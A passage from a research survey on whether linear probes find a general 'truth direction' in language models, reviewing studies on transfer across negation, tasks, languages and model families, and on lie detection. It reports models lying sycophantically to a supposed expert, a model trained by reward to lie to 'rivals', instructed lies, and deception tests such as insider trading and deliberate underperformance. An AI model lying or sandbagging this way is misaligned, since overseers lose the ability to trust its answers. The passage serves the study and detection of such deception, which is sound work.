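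Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, blame the model. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions of the same statements. The probes succeeded on the following numbers of topics:

| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
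| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

The type of probe made almost no difference in the more capable models, and one of the four types was the kind of neural network that Levinstein and Herrmann had used. Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that the earlier failure came from an inconsistency in the model, which a different probe would not have fixed.

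Their standard for success was low: any AUROC above 0.5 counted, so a probe at 0.55 would pass despite being too weak to detect falsehoods usefully. They also read each model at a single layer, and Poulis and colleagues' results show that moving a few layers can turn failure into success. Some models that look less consistent may reach the later stage at a deeper layer. The table suggests that capability matters, but comparing each model's best layer would give stronger evidence.

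Conjunctions and disjunctions were easier. Using Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues trained four types of probe on affirmative and negated statements together, then tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". All four passed on all six topics, though results for "or" were weaker on three. Judging a joined statement requires combining the truth values of both halves, so a probe that had learned only which words go together should have done poorly, particularly when one half was true and the other false.

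Bao and colleagues also checked that the truth direction came from the model's training and not from the probes themselves. When they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

### How much does the wording give away?

A probe might also succeed because a statement's wording reveals whether it is true, in which case the model's activations would add nothing. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested this on Marks and Tegmark's datasets with classifiers that used only short sequences of letters and words from each statement, without a language model or any knowledge of geography or Spanish.

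Within most of the sets, the wording-only classifiers did little better than guessing. The exceptions were the number comparisons, where they reached 99% accuracy for "larger than" and 97% for "smaller than". Marks and Tegmark used only numbers between 51 and 99, so a "larger than" statement that begins with "ninety-eight" is nearly always true. Training and testing a probe on either of these sets therefore reveals little about how a model represents truth.

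Transfer between sets is a better test, because most cues in the wording do not carry over. Garg trained the wording-only classifiers on one set, tested them on another and compared them with the difference-in-means probes that Marks and Tegmark had published:

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Llama-2-13B probe | Llama-2-70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both number comparisons | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
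| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the probes far exceed what the wording can explain. To put them on a common scale, Garg calculates how much of the possible improvement over the wording each probe achieved:

U = (probe accuracy − wording accuracy) / (1 − wording accuracy)

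For number comparisons and translations, this is (0.97 − 0.49) / 0.51, or 0.94. These two transfers are among the best evidence for a general truth direction, because the training and test sentences differ in both subject and template, and a classifier that uses only the wording performs at about chance.

In the last two rows, by contrast, the wording-only classifiers fall below 0.5 because the cues they learned predict the opposite label in the test set. A sentence starting with "Ninety-eight" tends to be true with "larger than" and false with "smaller than". The negated cities repeat every pair in the cities set with the opposite label, so a classifier that has memorised the pairs gets them wrong. A probe can easily beat these classifiers without showing useful transfer, so 0.5 is the fairer comparison. Against 0.5, only the 13-billion-parameter model's 0.75 on negated cities is a clear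 success, though a modest one. The larger model's 0.55 on "smaller than" is barely better than guessing, although in Marks and Tegmark's plots the two number sets separate along a common direction in that model.

The larger model also did worse on negated cities (0.37 against 0.75), contrary to the trend Bao and colleagues report. As in their study, each figure comes from one layer, and the larger model's layer may be one where t_P is still the longer of the two directions. Garg's comparison is not enough to tell whether this is so, but it does show that, among the published results, both strong transfers used training data that includes opposites and both weak ones used data without them.

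The wording-only classifiers are also a lenient test because they don't capture the association between Paris and France, so they cannot rule out that a probe detects close association. Balanced training does more to exclude this possibility, since association predicts truth in half of the sentences about cities and falsehood in the other half. Even with balanced training, Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate what is true from what most people believe.

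### Counting, arithmetic and a change of prompt

All the statements so far require a model to recall a fact or two. Poulis and colleagues also tried statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Others give the result of a calculation with one, two or three operations.

Probes trained on simple facts transferred well to negated and joined facts at layer 25 but poorly to counting over five cities. Training on lists of two cities, a closer task, did not help much. That probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for one trained on lists of five. Accuracy dropped markedly once the lists had three cities, even for probes trained on such lists. A model usually has to count when there are three cities, whereas with two it can just check that both are in the country.

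Arithmetic followed the same pattern. A probe trained on calculations with one operation did well on other one-operation calculations, worse on those with two operations and worse still on those with three. But the same probe transferred better to factual statements than to harder arithmetic, separating true from false with an average AUROC of 0.96 across simple, negated and joined statements.

These failures may partly reflect limits of the models, although Poulis and colleagues interpret them as a limit of truth directions. If a model with 8 billion parameters cannot work out (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) by the end of the sentence, its activations do not encode whether the statement is true, so a probe cannot detect it. The study does not report how often the models could answer these questions correctly, which would have distinguished the two explanations. Model limits explain the result for lists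 of five cities less well, because a probe trained on those lists reached 0.82, so the model must have had some information about the answer. The harder statements are also longer, which the researchers note as another possible cause.

The direction also changed when the prompt asked the model to judge the statement. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes on the last token. For simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to those found without the question, and at some layers the original probes failed badly on activations from the new prompts. Directions from differently worded questions were close to one another, and they transferred better from arithmetic to facts than directions found without a question. Probes trained on two-operation calculations transferred weakly to facts without a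 question but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with one.

The improvement depended on both the question and the "Answer:" that followed it. Replacing the question with a nonsense phrase or an instruction to read the sentence changed the directions less and left transfer about the same. When the researchers kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those for plain statements.

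The improvement may therefore depend on the model being about to answer "yes" or "no". A probe at the "Answer:" token could be detecting the upcoming reply rather than a judgement about the statement. The two agree whenever the model answers honestly, so testing the probe only on true and false statements cannot distinguish them. If the probe does detect the reply, it would classify a false statement as true when the model lies by answering "yes".

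## Truth across tasks and kinds of lying

Researchers wrote the short statements in those experiments and knew in advance which were true. A useful lie detector would have to judge a model's own output, on tasks from arithmetic to summarization. Researchers who test truth probes on more varied material disagree about whether a general truth direction exists, partly because they label different things. Some label whether a given answer is correct, others whether the model's own answer is correct, and others whether the model says what it believes.

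### One boundary or many

Researchers often train truth probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) did so with Llama-2-7B-chat in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. Their logistic regression probe was 82.3% accurate on new TruthfulQA answers but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. A difference-in-means probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct was more accurate on the other datasets, at 63.3%.

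Liu and colleagues then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, such as fact checking and sentiment analysis. They tested the probes on three kinds of task left out of training: short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion. The difference-in-means probe now reached 70.5% accuracy and logistic regression 69.2%, compared with 64.8% for asking the model. Training on more kinds of task improved accuracy, perhaps because features that track truth in only one dataset cancel out, much as balanced training data cancels the effect of negation. Using more examples from each dataset made little difference, as ten worked about as well as 800.

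The shared boundary captures only part of what probes can detect. When Liu and colleagues included the test datasets in training, logistic regression reached 79.1%, which is 29.1 points above guessing. The probe for unseen tasks was 19.2 points above guessing, about two-thirds as much. On one set of summaries, accuracy was 90.2% when training included that set and 64.0% when training excluded its task. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for some of the training and test datasets, so the probes may have learned something about its style. Style can't explain the whole result, because the difference-in-means probe reached 82.6% on science questions that came with their own wrong answers.

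These probes also use the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens, instead of the residual stream. Probes on the residual stream were at least three points less accurate, so the result is weaker evidence for a truth direction in the residual stream.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked three small chat models questions from seven datasets, used another model to judge whether each answer was correct, and trained a probe on each dataset. Probes transferred well among several sets of general-knowledge questions, but poorly between those sets and biology questions or mathematical word problems.

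In the main experiment, on Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues call this near-orthogonal, which is a generous definition, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Pairs with higher cosines transferred better, but the correlation of 0.59 accounts for only 35% of the variation in transfer and does not establish that the angle between the probes causes transfer to fail.

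Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use as few coordinates of the activation as possible. Most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of their coordinates. This is weak evidence that the representations are separate, because when several coordinates carry the same information, two sparse probes may use different ones.

Their tests with mixed training data are more informative. A probe trained on six of the datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Even the best weighted combination of the six other probes, with weights fitted to the seventh dataset, did worse than that probe. But a probe trained on all seven datasets together was only slightly worse than the seven separate ones, which is evidence against the conclusion that models have several "irreconcilable" geometries of truth.

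The two studies also use different kinds of answers. Liu and colleagues gave the model right and wrong answers, and it may have had the information to tell them apart. Azizian and colleagues labelled the model's own answers. When a model gets a question wrong, it often lacks the information needed to answer correctly, so its activations may contain nothing that marks the answer as false. A probe must then rely on signs of uncertainty, which could differ between trivia and arithmetic even if the model represents falsehoods it can identify the same way in both.

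### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides are partly right. They suggest that a model has some directions that separate true from false almost everywhere, some that work in a few areas and some that work in only one. A probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of these, so it may fail on other datasets even if a more general direction exists.

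They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of truth. Definitional truths include the number of sides of a triangle, and empirical truths include the boiling point of water. Logical truths follow from an inference, fictional truths hold within a story, and ethical truths concern whether an action is wrong. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 true and false statements of each kind except the ethical ones, which came from an existing dataset. Gemini made statements false in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or substituting a name, so the false statements don't all share one cue in their wording.

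Ying and colleagues also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they recorded Llama's answers to multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. In the matching honest case, the same expert agreed with the model's original answer and the model kept it.

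Some of these switches may not be lies. A model could reasonably treat a physics professor's opinion as evidence, and Llama switched more often when it was less confident in its original answer. The probe results were similar when Ying and colleagues kept only confident original answers or only correct ones, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

For lies that go against the user's expectations, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They labelled false statements as honest, because the user had asked for them, and true statements as lies. This separates literal truth from what the user expects, which are the same in most datasets.

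Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes for the five kinds of truth also transferred well to one another and to some existing tests of deception, including insider trading and deliberate underperformance. But on the two new datasets of lies, their AUROC was only about 0.55. A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe.

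For lies that go against expectations, the labels are the opposite of literal truth. A probe that tracked literal truth would therefore have an AUROC near 0 on these lies, while one that tracked whether a statement did what the user asked would have an AUROC near 1. The probes failed here with an AUROC around 0.55, which suggests that they tracked neither consistently. In the other direction, a probe trained on these lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. One would expect this partial reversal if the probe had learned something about literal falsehood.

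### Perpendicular probes that agree

The ordinary cosine similarity did not predict which probes would transfer. It was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including some with excellent transfer. For example, the probe for definitional truths had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones, while the probe for sycophantic lies reached only 0.60 on definitional truths. Ying and colleagues therefore used a version of cosine similarity that takes into account how much the activations actually vary in each direction:

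cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the directions of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Its diagonal entries give the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries describe how the coordinates vary together.

The following four statements show why this matters. Each statement has two coordinates, and the probes point along (1, 1) and (1, −1).

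| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| True | (3, −1) | 2 | 4 |
| False | (−3, 1) | −2 | −4 |
| False | (−3, −1) | −4 | −2 |

The probes are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0, yet both give every true statement a positive score and every false one a negative score. The first coordinate has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, and they do not vary together. The weighted cosine is therefore

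(9 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × (−1)) / √((9 + 1)(9 + 1)) = 8/10 = 0.8

The probes differ only in the second coordinate, which varies too little to affect how they sort these statements. The same thing can happen in Llama, whose residual stream has 8,192 dimensions. Ying and colleagues estimate that fewer than 200 dimensions account for most of the variation in their data. Noise in the rest can make two probes point in different directions while hardly changing their scores.

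Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine accounted for at least 95% and the ordinary cosine for as little as 1%.

These figures are partly expected from how the weighted cosine is defined. It is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because its numerator is the covariance of the scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. One of the probes was trained on the same kind of data as the test dataset and sorts it almost perfectly. If the other probe's scores correlate strongly with that probe's scores, it will also sort the data well. If the scores are uncorrelated, it will do little better than guessing, and if they are negatively correlated, it will reverse the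 order.

The measure is also of limited use for predicting transfer. Calculating it requires activations from the new task and a probe trained on labelled examples of that task, and a researcher could use the same examples to measure transfer directly. The measure does show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence that a model represents truth separately in two tasks. This weakens the geometric part of Azizian and colleagues' argument, although their probes still failed on other tasks.

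### What a failed transfer shows

Ying and colleagues point out that two tasks can share a truth direction even when a probe trained on one fails on the other, though researchers sometimes conclude otherwise. Suppose true and false statements about history have activations of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while those about chemistry have (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained on history points along (1, 0) and scores every chemistry statement 0, so its AUROC there is 0.5. The chemistry probe fails on history in the same way. But the direction (1, 1) scores every true statement 1 and every false one −1 on both topics.

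The example also shows that a joint probe's success is weak evidence for a general truth direction. (1, 1) could be a general truth direction alongside (1, −1), which points from false to true in history and from true to false in chemistry. Bürger and colleagues describe affirmative and negated sentences this way. Or the model could have two unrelated directions, with (1, 1) as their sum. Both descriptions fit the same four points. If the second coordinate represented politeness in emails instead of truth in chemistry, (1, 1) would still separate true history and polite emails from false history and rude emails.

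A joint probe that works on every task in its training data therefore cannot show whether the model has a general concept of truth. Azizian and colleagues added the seven separate probes together, and the sum worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven datasets. They take this as further evidence that the directions are orthogonal, since overlapping probes might interfere with one another. But the result is also consistent with probes that share a component, since adding them would strengthen that component.

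Testing the joint probe on a new task gives better evidence. If truth in music depended on a third coordinate, a direction built from history and chemistry would give every statement about music a score of 0. A direction that reflected something common to all subjects should still work. The joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* does not provide this evidence, because its training data included examples of both new kinds of lie. Liu and colleagues did test their probe on new kinds of task, and its 70% accuracy there is evidence of a modest shared component.

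Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, provide more evidence of this kind. They trained probes on correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA and tested them on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims from three other datasets. They then trained on three of the four datasets at a time and tested on the one they had left out. The table gives the average AUROC on the three datasets other than TruthfulQA for six of their eight models:

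| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA alone | Trained on several datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The test dataset never appeared in training, so these gains can't come from adding its own direction to the mixture. Joint training helped all five post-trained models but barely helped GPT-2 Large, which is a base model. Every base model in the study was also smaller than every post-trained one, so either size or post-training could explain the difference.

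The TruthfulQA probes did worst on HaluEval, a test of made-up content in which a language model wrote the false answers. Their AUROCs were between 0.18 and 0.47, whereas a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of 0.08. Cho and colleagues attribute the failure to this difference in direction, but perpendicular directions alone would suggest an AUROC near 0.5, not 0.18. The weighted cosine could explain an AUROC so far below 0.5. In the four-statement example, (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are perpendicular, but their scores have a correlation of −0.8.

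Cho and colleagues left HaluEval, their hardest case, out of the averages for joint training because its format differs so much from TruthfulQA's. The recovery in the table therefore excludes it. The native AUROC of 0.99 could also mean that the HaluEval probe detects some peculiarity of the machine-written answers instead of whether they are true.

Tests on unseen tasks support the idea that a single truth direction can be used to judge supplied answers across fairly similar questions. They do not show that this direction also detects a model's own mistakes, and Azizian and colleagues found that performance at detecting such mistakes dropped sharply on unseen tasks. They also do not show that a detector trained on known kinds of lie will catch a new kind, and Ying and colleagues warn that it may not.

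### Separating general from specific directions

If general and specific directions coexist, removing one kind should leave the other. Ying and colleagues tried this by training a probe on all their datasets, removing its direction from every activation, training another probe on what remained, and repeating. The resulting directions were perpendicular to one another, and several were accurate on every dataset. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading.

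They next removed directions common to smaller groups of datasets and trained a new series of probes on each dataset alone. These probes were accurate on their own dataset and close to chance on nearly all the others. The text gives the number of shared directions removed beforehand as 14, but a figure gives 21, so it is hard to say exactly how specific the remaining directions are.

Some of the probes that work on only one dataset may detect how Gemini worded the false statements rather than a kind of truth. A wording cue would also separate true from false in one dataset and fail in the others. Testing a classifier that uses only the wording, as Garg did for the older datasets, would help distinguish the two.

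In another experiment, Ying and colleagues used LEACE, which removes all the information that a linear probe could use to predict a chosen label. They erased one kind of truth at a time and trained new probes on the edited activations. Performance on the erased kind fell to chance, but probes for the other kinds were still nearly perfect on their own data. The five kinds of truth therefore don't all depend on a single direction, because erasing one kind would then have destroyed the rest.

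Erasing one kind of truth also broke transfer between some of the remaining datasets but not others. Ying and colleagues fitted these results with a model of which datasets share directions. Directions shared by three to six datasets had the most weight in the fitted model, more than a direction common to all of them. This supports the idea of a spectrum, but suggests that most of what the datasets have in common comes from directions that only some of them share, and that a fully general direction plays a smaller part.

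Finally, they tested whether the directions affect what a model says. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 factual questions, each with the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as the name of another person. They measured how steering changed the difference

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Steering with the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. Steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07, making the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. The specific directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely but had a larger effect on the wrong one.

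Specific directions were therefore better at making the model favour correct answers, but the effects were small. They were largest when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer and close to zero when it favoured the wrong one, so steering mostly changed the model's confidence rather than its choice. Specific directions also had an advantage because the test used factual questions and most of those directions came from factual datasets. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more than the general direction did.

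Cho and colleagues found a larger effect when they steered with a TruthfulQA direction on new questions from TruthfulQA. Qwen2-7B's error rate was 61% when they pushed activations towards incorrect answers and 52% when they pushed them towards correct ones. Random directions changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A direction from one dataset can therefore influence answers to similar questions, but Cho and colleagues did not test whether it also influences answers on other datasets.

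Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones and that only the specific ones affect the model's output. If so, the general direction would be useful for detecting falsehoods but not for preventing them. Their experiment used one small model and one kind of question, so it cannot establish this. The suggestion does fit the history and chemistry example, in which pushing an activation along (1, 1) to improve an answer about history would also push it along the chemistry direction.

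### Truth or the answer the situation calls for

Joint training can also reveal that a probe has learned something other than truth. When the true answer is also the one the model should give, a probe might be detecting either that the answer is true or that the model should give it. This ambiguity applies to the probe that Poulis and colleagues placed just before the model's reply.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, separated the two with a simple game. The prompt tells a model that a secret value is 0 or 1, and then either an "ally" or a "rival" asks for it. The model should tell the truth to allies and lie to rivals:

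| Who asks | Secret value | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the last two columns are identical, so a probe trained only on those cases gets the same labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the answer the game calls for. For rivals, the columns are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for detecting the required answer on those cases is 1 minus its AUROC for detecting the truth.

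Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival cases, across three separately trained copies of the model, which means it ranked the cases almost perfectly in reverse. A probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the secret value despite the first probe's low score.

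This is a particularly clear example of transfer failing even though the information is present. Separating the two labels may not account for the whole improvement, because the probe trained on both groups also had about twice as many examples. The failure also depended on the layer. Probes trained on allies worked perfectly on rivals at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones, closer to where the model produces its answer.

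Training a new probe for each condition can also give the false impression that a truth direction fails to transfer. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of an instruction to lie to rivals and trained a new probe on the ally cases for each. The AUROCs on rival cases ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of the truth. With one fixed probe for all 14 versions, they ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one version, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same rival cases. Both were perfectly accurate on the ally cases, so testing them on honest examples could not have shown which would work on lies.

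Here too, the probe that detected the truth best was not the most effective for steering. In a version of Gemma that followed an instruction to lie, the share of truthful answers when the secret value was 1 varied between 37% and 52% under steering with the direction from both groups, and between 16% and 93% with the direction from allies alone. Steering may have pushed the model towards answering "1" regardless of the truth, since the direction from both groups produced no truthful answers when the secret value was 0.

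Detecting a lie in the game is also much easier than detecting a real one, because the prompt states the secret value and a probe may read a stored copy of it. Jayabahu tested a harder version in which the model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both groups was at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma but reached an AUROC of 1.000 in later layers, so it can detect a value that the model has to infer. But a probe trained on the original game did not transfer reliably to the harder one. In the Gemma model trained by reward, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a probe trained on the harder game reached 1.000.

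Training on both groups requires labelled examples of the model lying. Someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught in a lie would not have these examples, and the experiment does not show how to find the right direction without them.

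## Truth across languages and model families

Nearly all the truth experiments discussed so far used English, and their probes were trained and tested within a single model. For refusal, Wang and colleagues used PolyRefuse to show that a direction from one language works in many others, and Bosco and Srinivasan transferred one from Llama to Falcon-Mamba. There is much less evidence on whether truth directions transfer in these ways. There seem to be only two direct tests across languages, one of them only in German, and the one attempt to transfer a lie detector between separately trained models gave mixed results.

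### From English to German

Bürger and colleagues used DeepL to translate the first 50 statements on each of their six topics into German, along with the negated versions. The first author, a native German speaker, checked the 600 translations. The general truth direction t_G, found with English statements, also separated true from false statements in German. The German statements did not require a third dimension beyond t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P.

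This is direct transfer, and surface wording is less likely to explain it than in most transfer tests. Garg predicted truth without a language model by using short sequences of letters and words, but these mostly change in translation, apart from names.

But German is closely related to English and well represented in training data, so success there is weak evidence of transfer to languages like Thai or Yoruba. The test also measured only classification, whereas Wang and colleagues changed their models' behavior.

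### Lies in five languages

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tested more distant languages, using questions about capital cities in English, Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German and one small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For each fact, Nyoma compared the model's activations when it answered honestly with those when a prompt had told it to lie. In most of the paper's experiments, that prompt sets up a fiction game in which the right answer is wrong and the model must stay in character. A probe trained only on the English examples had an AUROC of 1.000 in each of the other four languages.

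The lie prompts averaged 72.9 tokens and the honest ones 42.8, so the probe might have detected length. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until the lengths matched, and the AUROC stayed at 1.000.

Padding rules out prompt length as the cue, but the filler is itself a new cue. In a related experiment, the filler was the word "Note:" repeated. If Nyoma used the same filler in every language, a classifier that detected only the filler would also score 1.000 in all of them. Even without the filler, a probe could detect that the prompt sets up a game, and the idea of a game should transfer to Russian as easily as the idea of a lie. Nyoma gives a similar warning about the perfect transfer of probes between geography, science and history, because all the lie prompts shared one template. That warning also applies to the cross-language results, although the paper presents them as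 its cleanest evidence.

A steering experiment on the same model makes this explanation more plausible. Nyoma added the difference between lying and honest activations while the model answered eight questions honestly. The model drifted into storytelling, giving "Harmony" for Mercury and "Snowfall" for Everest, and never produced a plausible false answer. Nyoma concludes that researchers can detect deception in the activations but cannot induce it by steering. The direction may represent fiction rather than deception. Prompts that keep the same game but have true answers would help separate the two.

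Even if the probe detects lying, the result covers only one kind of fact, one 1.5-billion-parameter model, and lies the model was instructed to tell.

### The same claims in eight languages

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) has much better data for comparing languages. The team used 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. They asked eight chat models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, to judge each claim by replying TRUE or FALSE, and measured how strongly each model favoured TRUE. They also trained a separate linear probe on the activations for each language.

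The models' own verdicts had an average AUROC of 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages, while the probes reached 0.935 and 0.910. The gap was largest for Llama-3.2-3B in Arabic, where the verdict scored 0.523, close to chance, and the probe scored 0.871. The model's activations therefore contained information about the Arabic claims that its answers did not reflect. This resembles the refusal results in which models detected harm in a low-resource language but answered anyway.

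Each language had its own probe, so these scores show that the information is present in every language. They do not show that it lies along a common direction, because the Arabic probe could be perpendicular to the English one and score just as well. Scoring the English probe on Arabic activations would have tested this, but the main results do not include that score.

One direction does stay fixed in all eight languages. The models always answer with the English words TRUE and FALSE, so the score for a claim is

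s = (w_TRUE − w_FALSE) · h

where h is the activation at the last layer and each w is the vector the model uses to score that word as its next token. This direction works outside English with an AUROC of 0.823, but it measures the reply the model is about to give. A model could work out truth separately in each language and still send every result to the same two words.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that each language holds the same information in a rotated position, where the model's later layers read it less well. To test this, they fitted a shift and a rotation from each language to English on 750 pairs of translated claims, applied them at up to three layers, and scored the verdicts on the other 750 claims. In Arabic, Llama-3.2-3B's AUROC rose from 0.523 to 0.841. The averages outside English, from the runs that included the controls, were:

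| Change to the activations | AUROC of the verdict |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Fitted shift and rotation | 0.853 |
| Unconstrained linear map | 0.786 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Fitted on mismatched claims | 0.621 |

The researchers used truth labels only to choose the layers, so the rotation could not simply learn which claims were true. Its success suggests that the representations of these claims form similar shapes in different languages but do not quite line up, at least in small models. In Qwen2.5-32B there was almost nothing to correct, since the verdicts scored 0.885 in English and 0.879 in the other languages before any rotation.

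Ahmad and colleagues first thought that the model's verdict failed outside English because the truth direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the reply. They dropped this explanation because the angle was also about 90 degrees in English, where the verdicts were good. As with Ying and colleagues' probes, the angle alone does not show how well a direction separates true claims from false ones.

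The claims are also less varied than the paper says. It describes them as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, but all 18 listed sentence templates are encyclopedic, and three of them (twin cities, shared borders and official languages) supply 73% of the claims. A probe that transferred perfectly on this set might still work only for geography.

### Truthful answers and shared directions

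*Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) measures only the answers models give, although its title suggests a concept of truth that all languages share. Professional translators put the 817 questions of TruthfulQA into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. A judge model then rated the answers of 12 Llama and Gemma models, half base and half post-trained.

| Average rating | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
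|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, post-trained models | 76.5% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 67.1% | 55.1% |
| Truthful, base models | 46.3% | 51.7% | 50.0% | 54.1% | 42.1% |
| Informative, base models | 94.0% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 93.5% |

The base models seem more truthful in Galician than in English. Calvo Figueras and colleagues attribute this to the models more often giving answers such as "I have no comment" in Galician, which TruthfulQA counts as truthful. Scores can therefore rise for reasons unrelated to how a model represents truth.

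Even a fair score would not show whether languages share a direction. A model could answer equally well in English and Spanish using a different direction for each. It could also use one direction for English and Basque but answer badly in Basque because it knows fewer facts in that language or because its answers do not reflect information it has, as with Llama-3.2-3B in Arabic.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) use "transfer" in yet another sense in *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer*. They trained base models further on translations rich in facts, then tested them on TruthfulQA in nine languages. In Llama-3-8B, the average score for answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 31.5% to 37.4%. The English score also rose, from 36.6% to 44.9%, so the other languages were not simply catching up with English.

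Before that training, they also measured the distance between a model's activations for the same sentence in different languages. The distance was smallest partway through the network, such as at layer 14 in Gemma-7B. This suggests where to look for a shared truth direction, but the sentences were ordinary translations with no true and false versions to compare.

### The same two directions in several families

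In the best-known study of truth directions across model families, Bürger and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then found similar pairs of directions in chat versions of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-27B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. They call the pattern universal and see it as support for the hypothesis that advanced models are converging on similar representations. However, they fitted the directions separately in each model and did not test whether Llama's directions work in Gemma.

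Part of the pattern also follows from the method. Let a be half the difference between the true and false means for affirmative sentences, and n the same for negated ones. With balanced data, the fitted directions are

t_G = (a + n)/2  t_P = (a − n)/2

The formula gives a t_G and a t_P for any two vectors a and n, in any model, so finding two directions is unsurprising when the fit uses two kinds of sentence. t_G also works on topics left out of the fitting, which is informative because the formula does not guarantee it.

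### Comparing models through anchor prompts

Nyoma attempted actual transfer between families. To get round the differences between their activation spaces, Nyoma gave each model the same 48 neutral prompts, called anchors, and described every other activation x by its cosine similarity to each anchor's activation a_i:

c_i = (x · a_i) / (|x| |a_i|)

Every activation becomes a list of 48 numbers, regardless of model size, and rotating the whole space leaves the list unchanged. Suppose a toy model has anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a statement at (3, 4). The statement's list is its cosine similarities to the two anchors, (0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn moves the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the statement to (−4, 3), and the list is still (0.6, 0.8). A probe trained on such lists from one model can therefore run on lists from another.

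This is a kind of mapped transfer. A linear probe that gives weight v_i to the i-th similarity measures each activation along the direction

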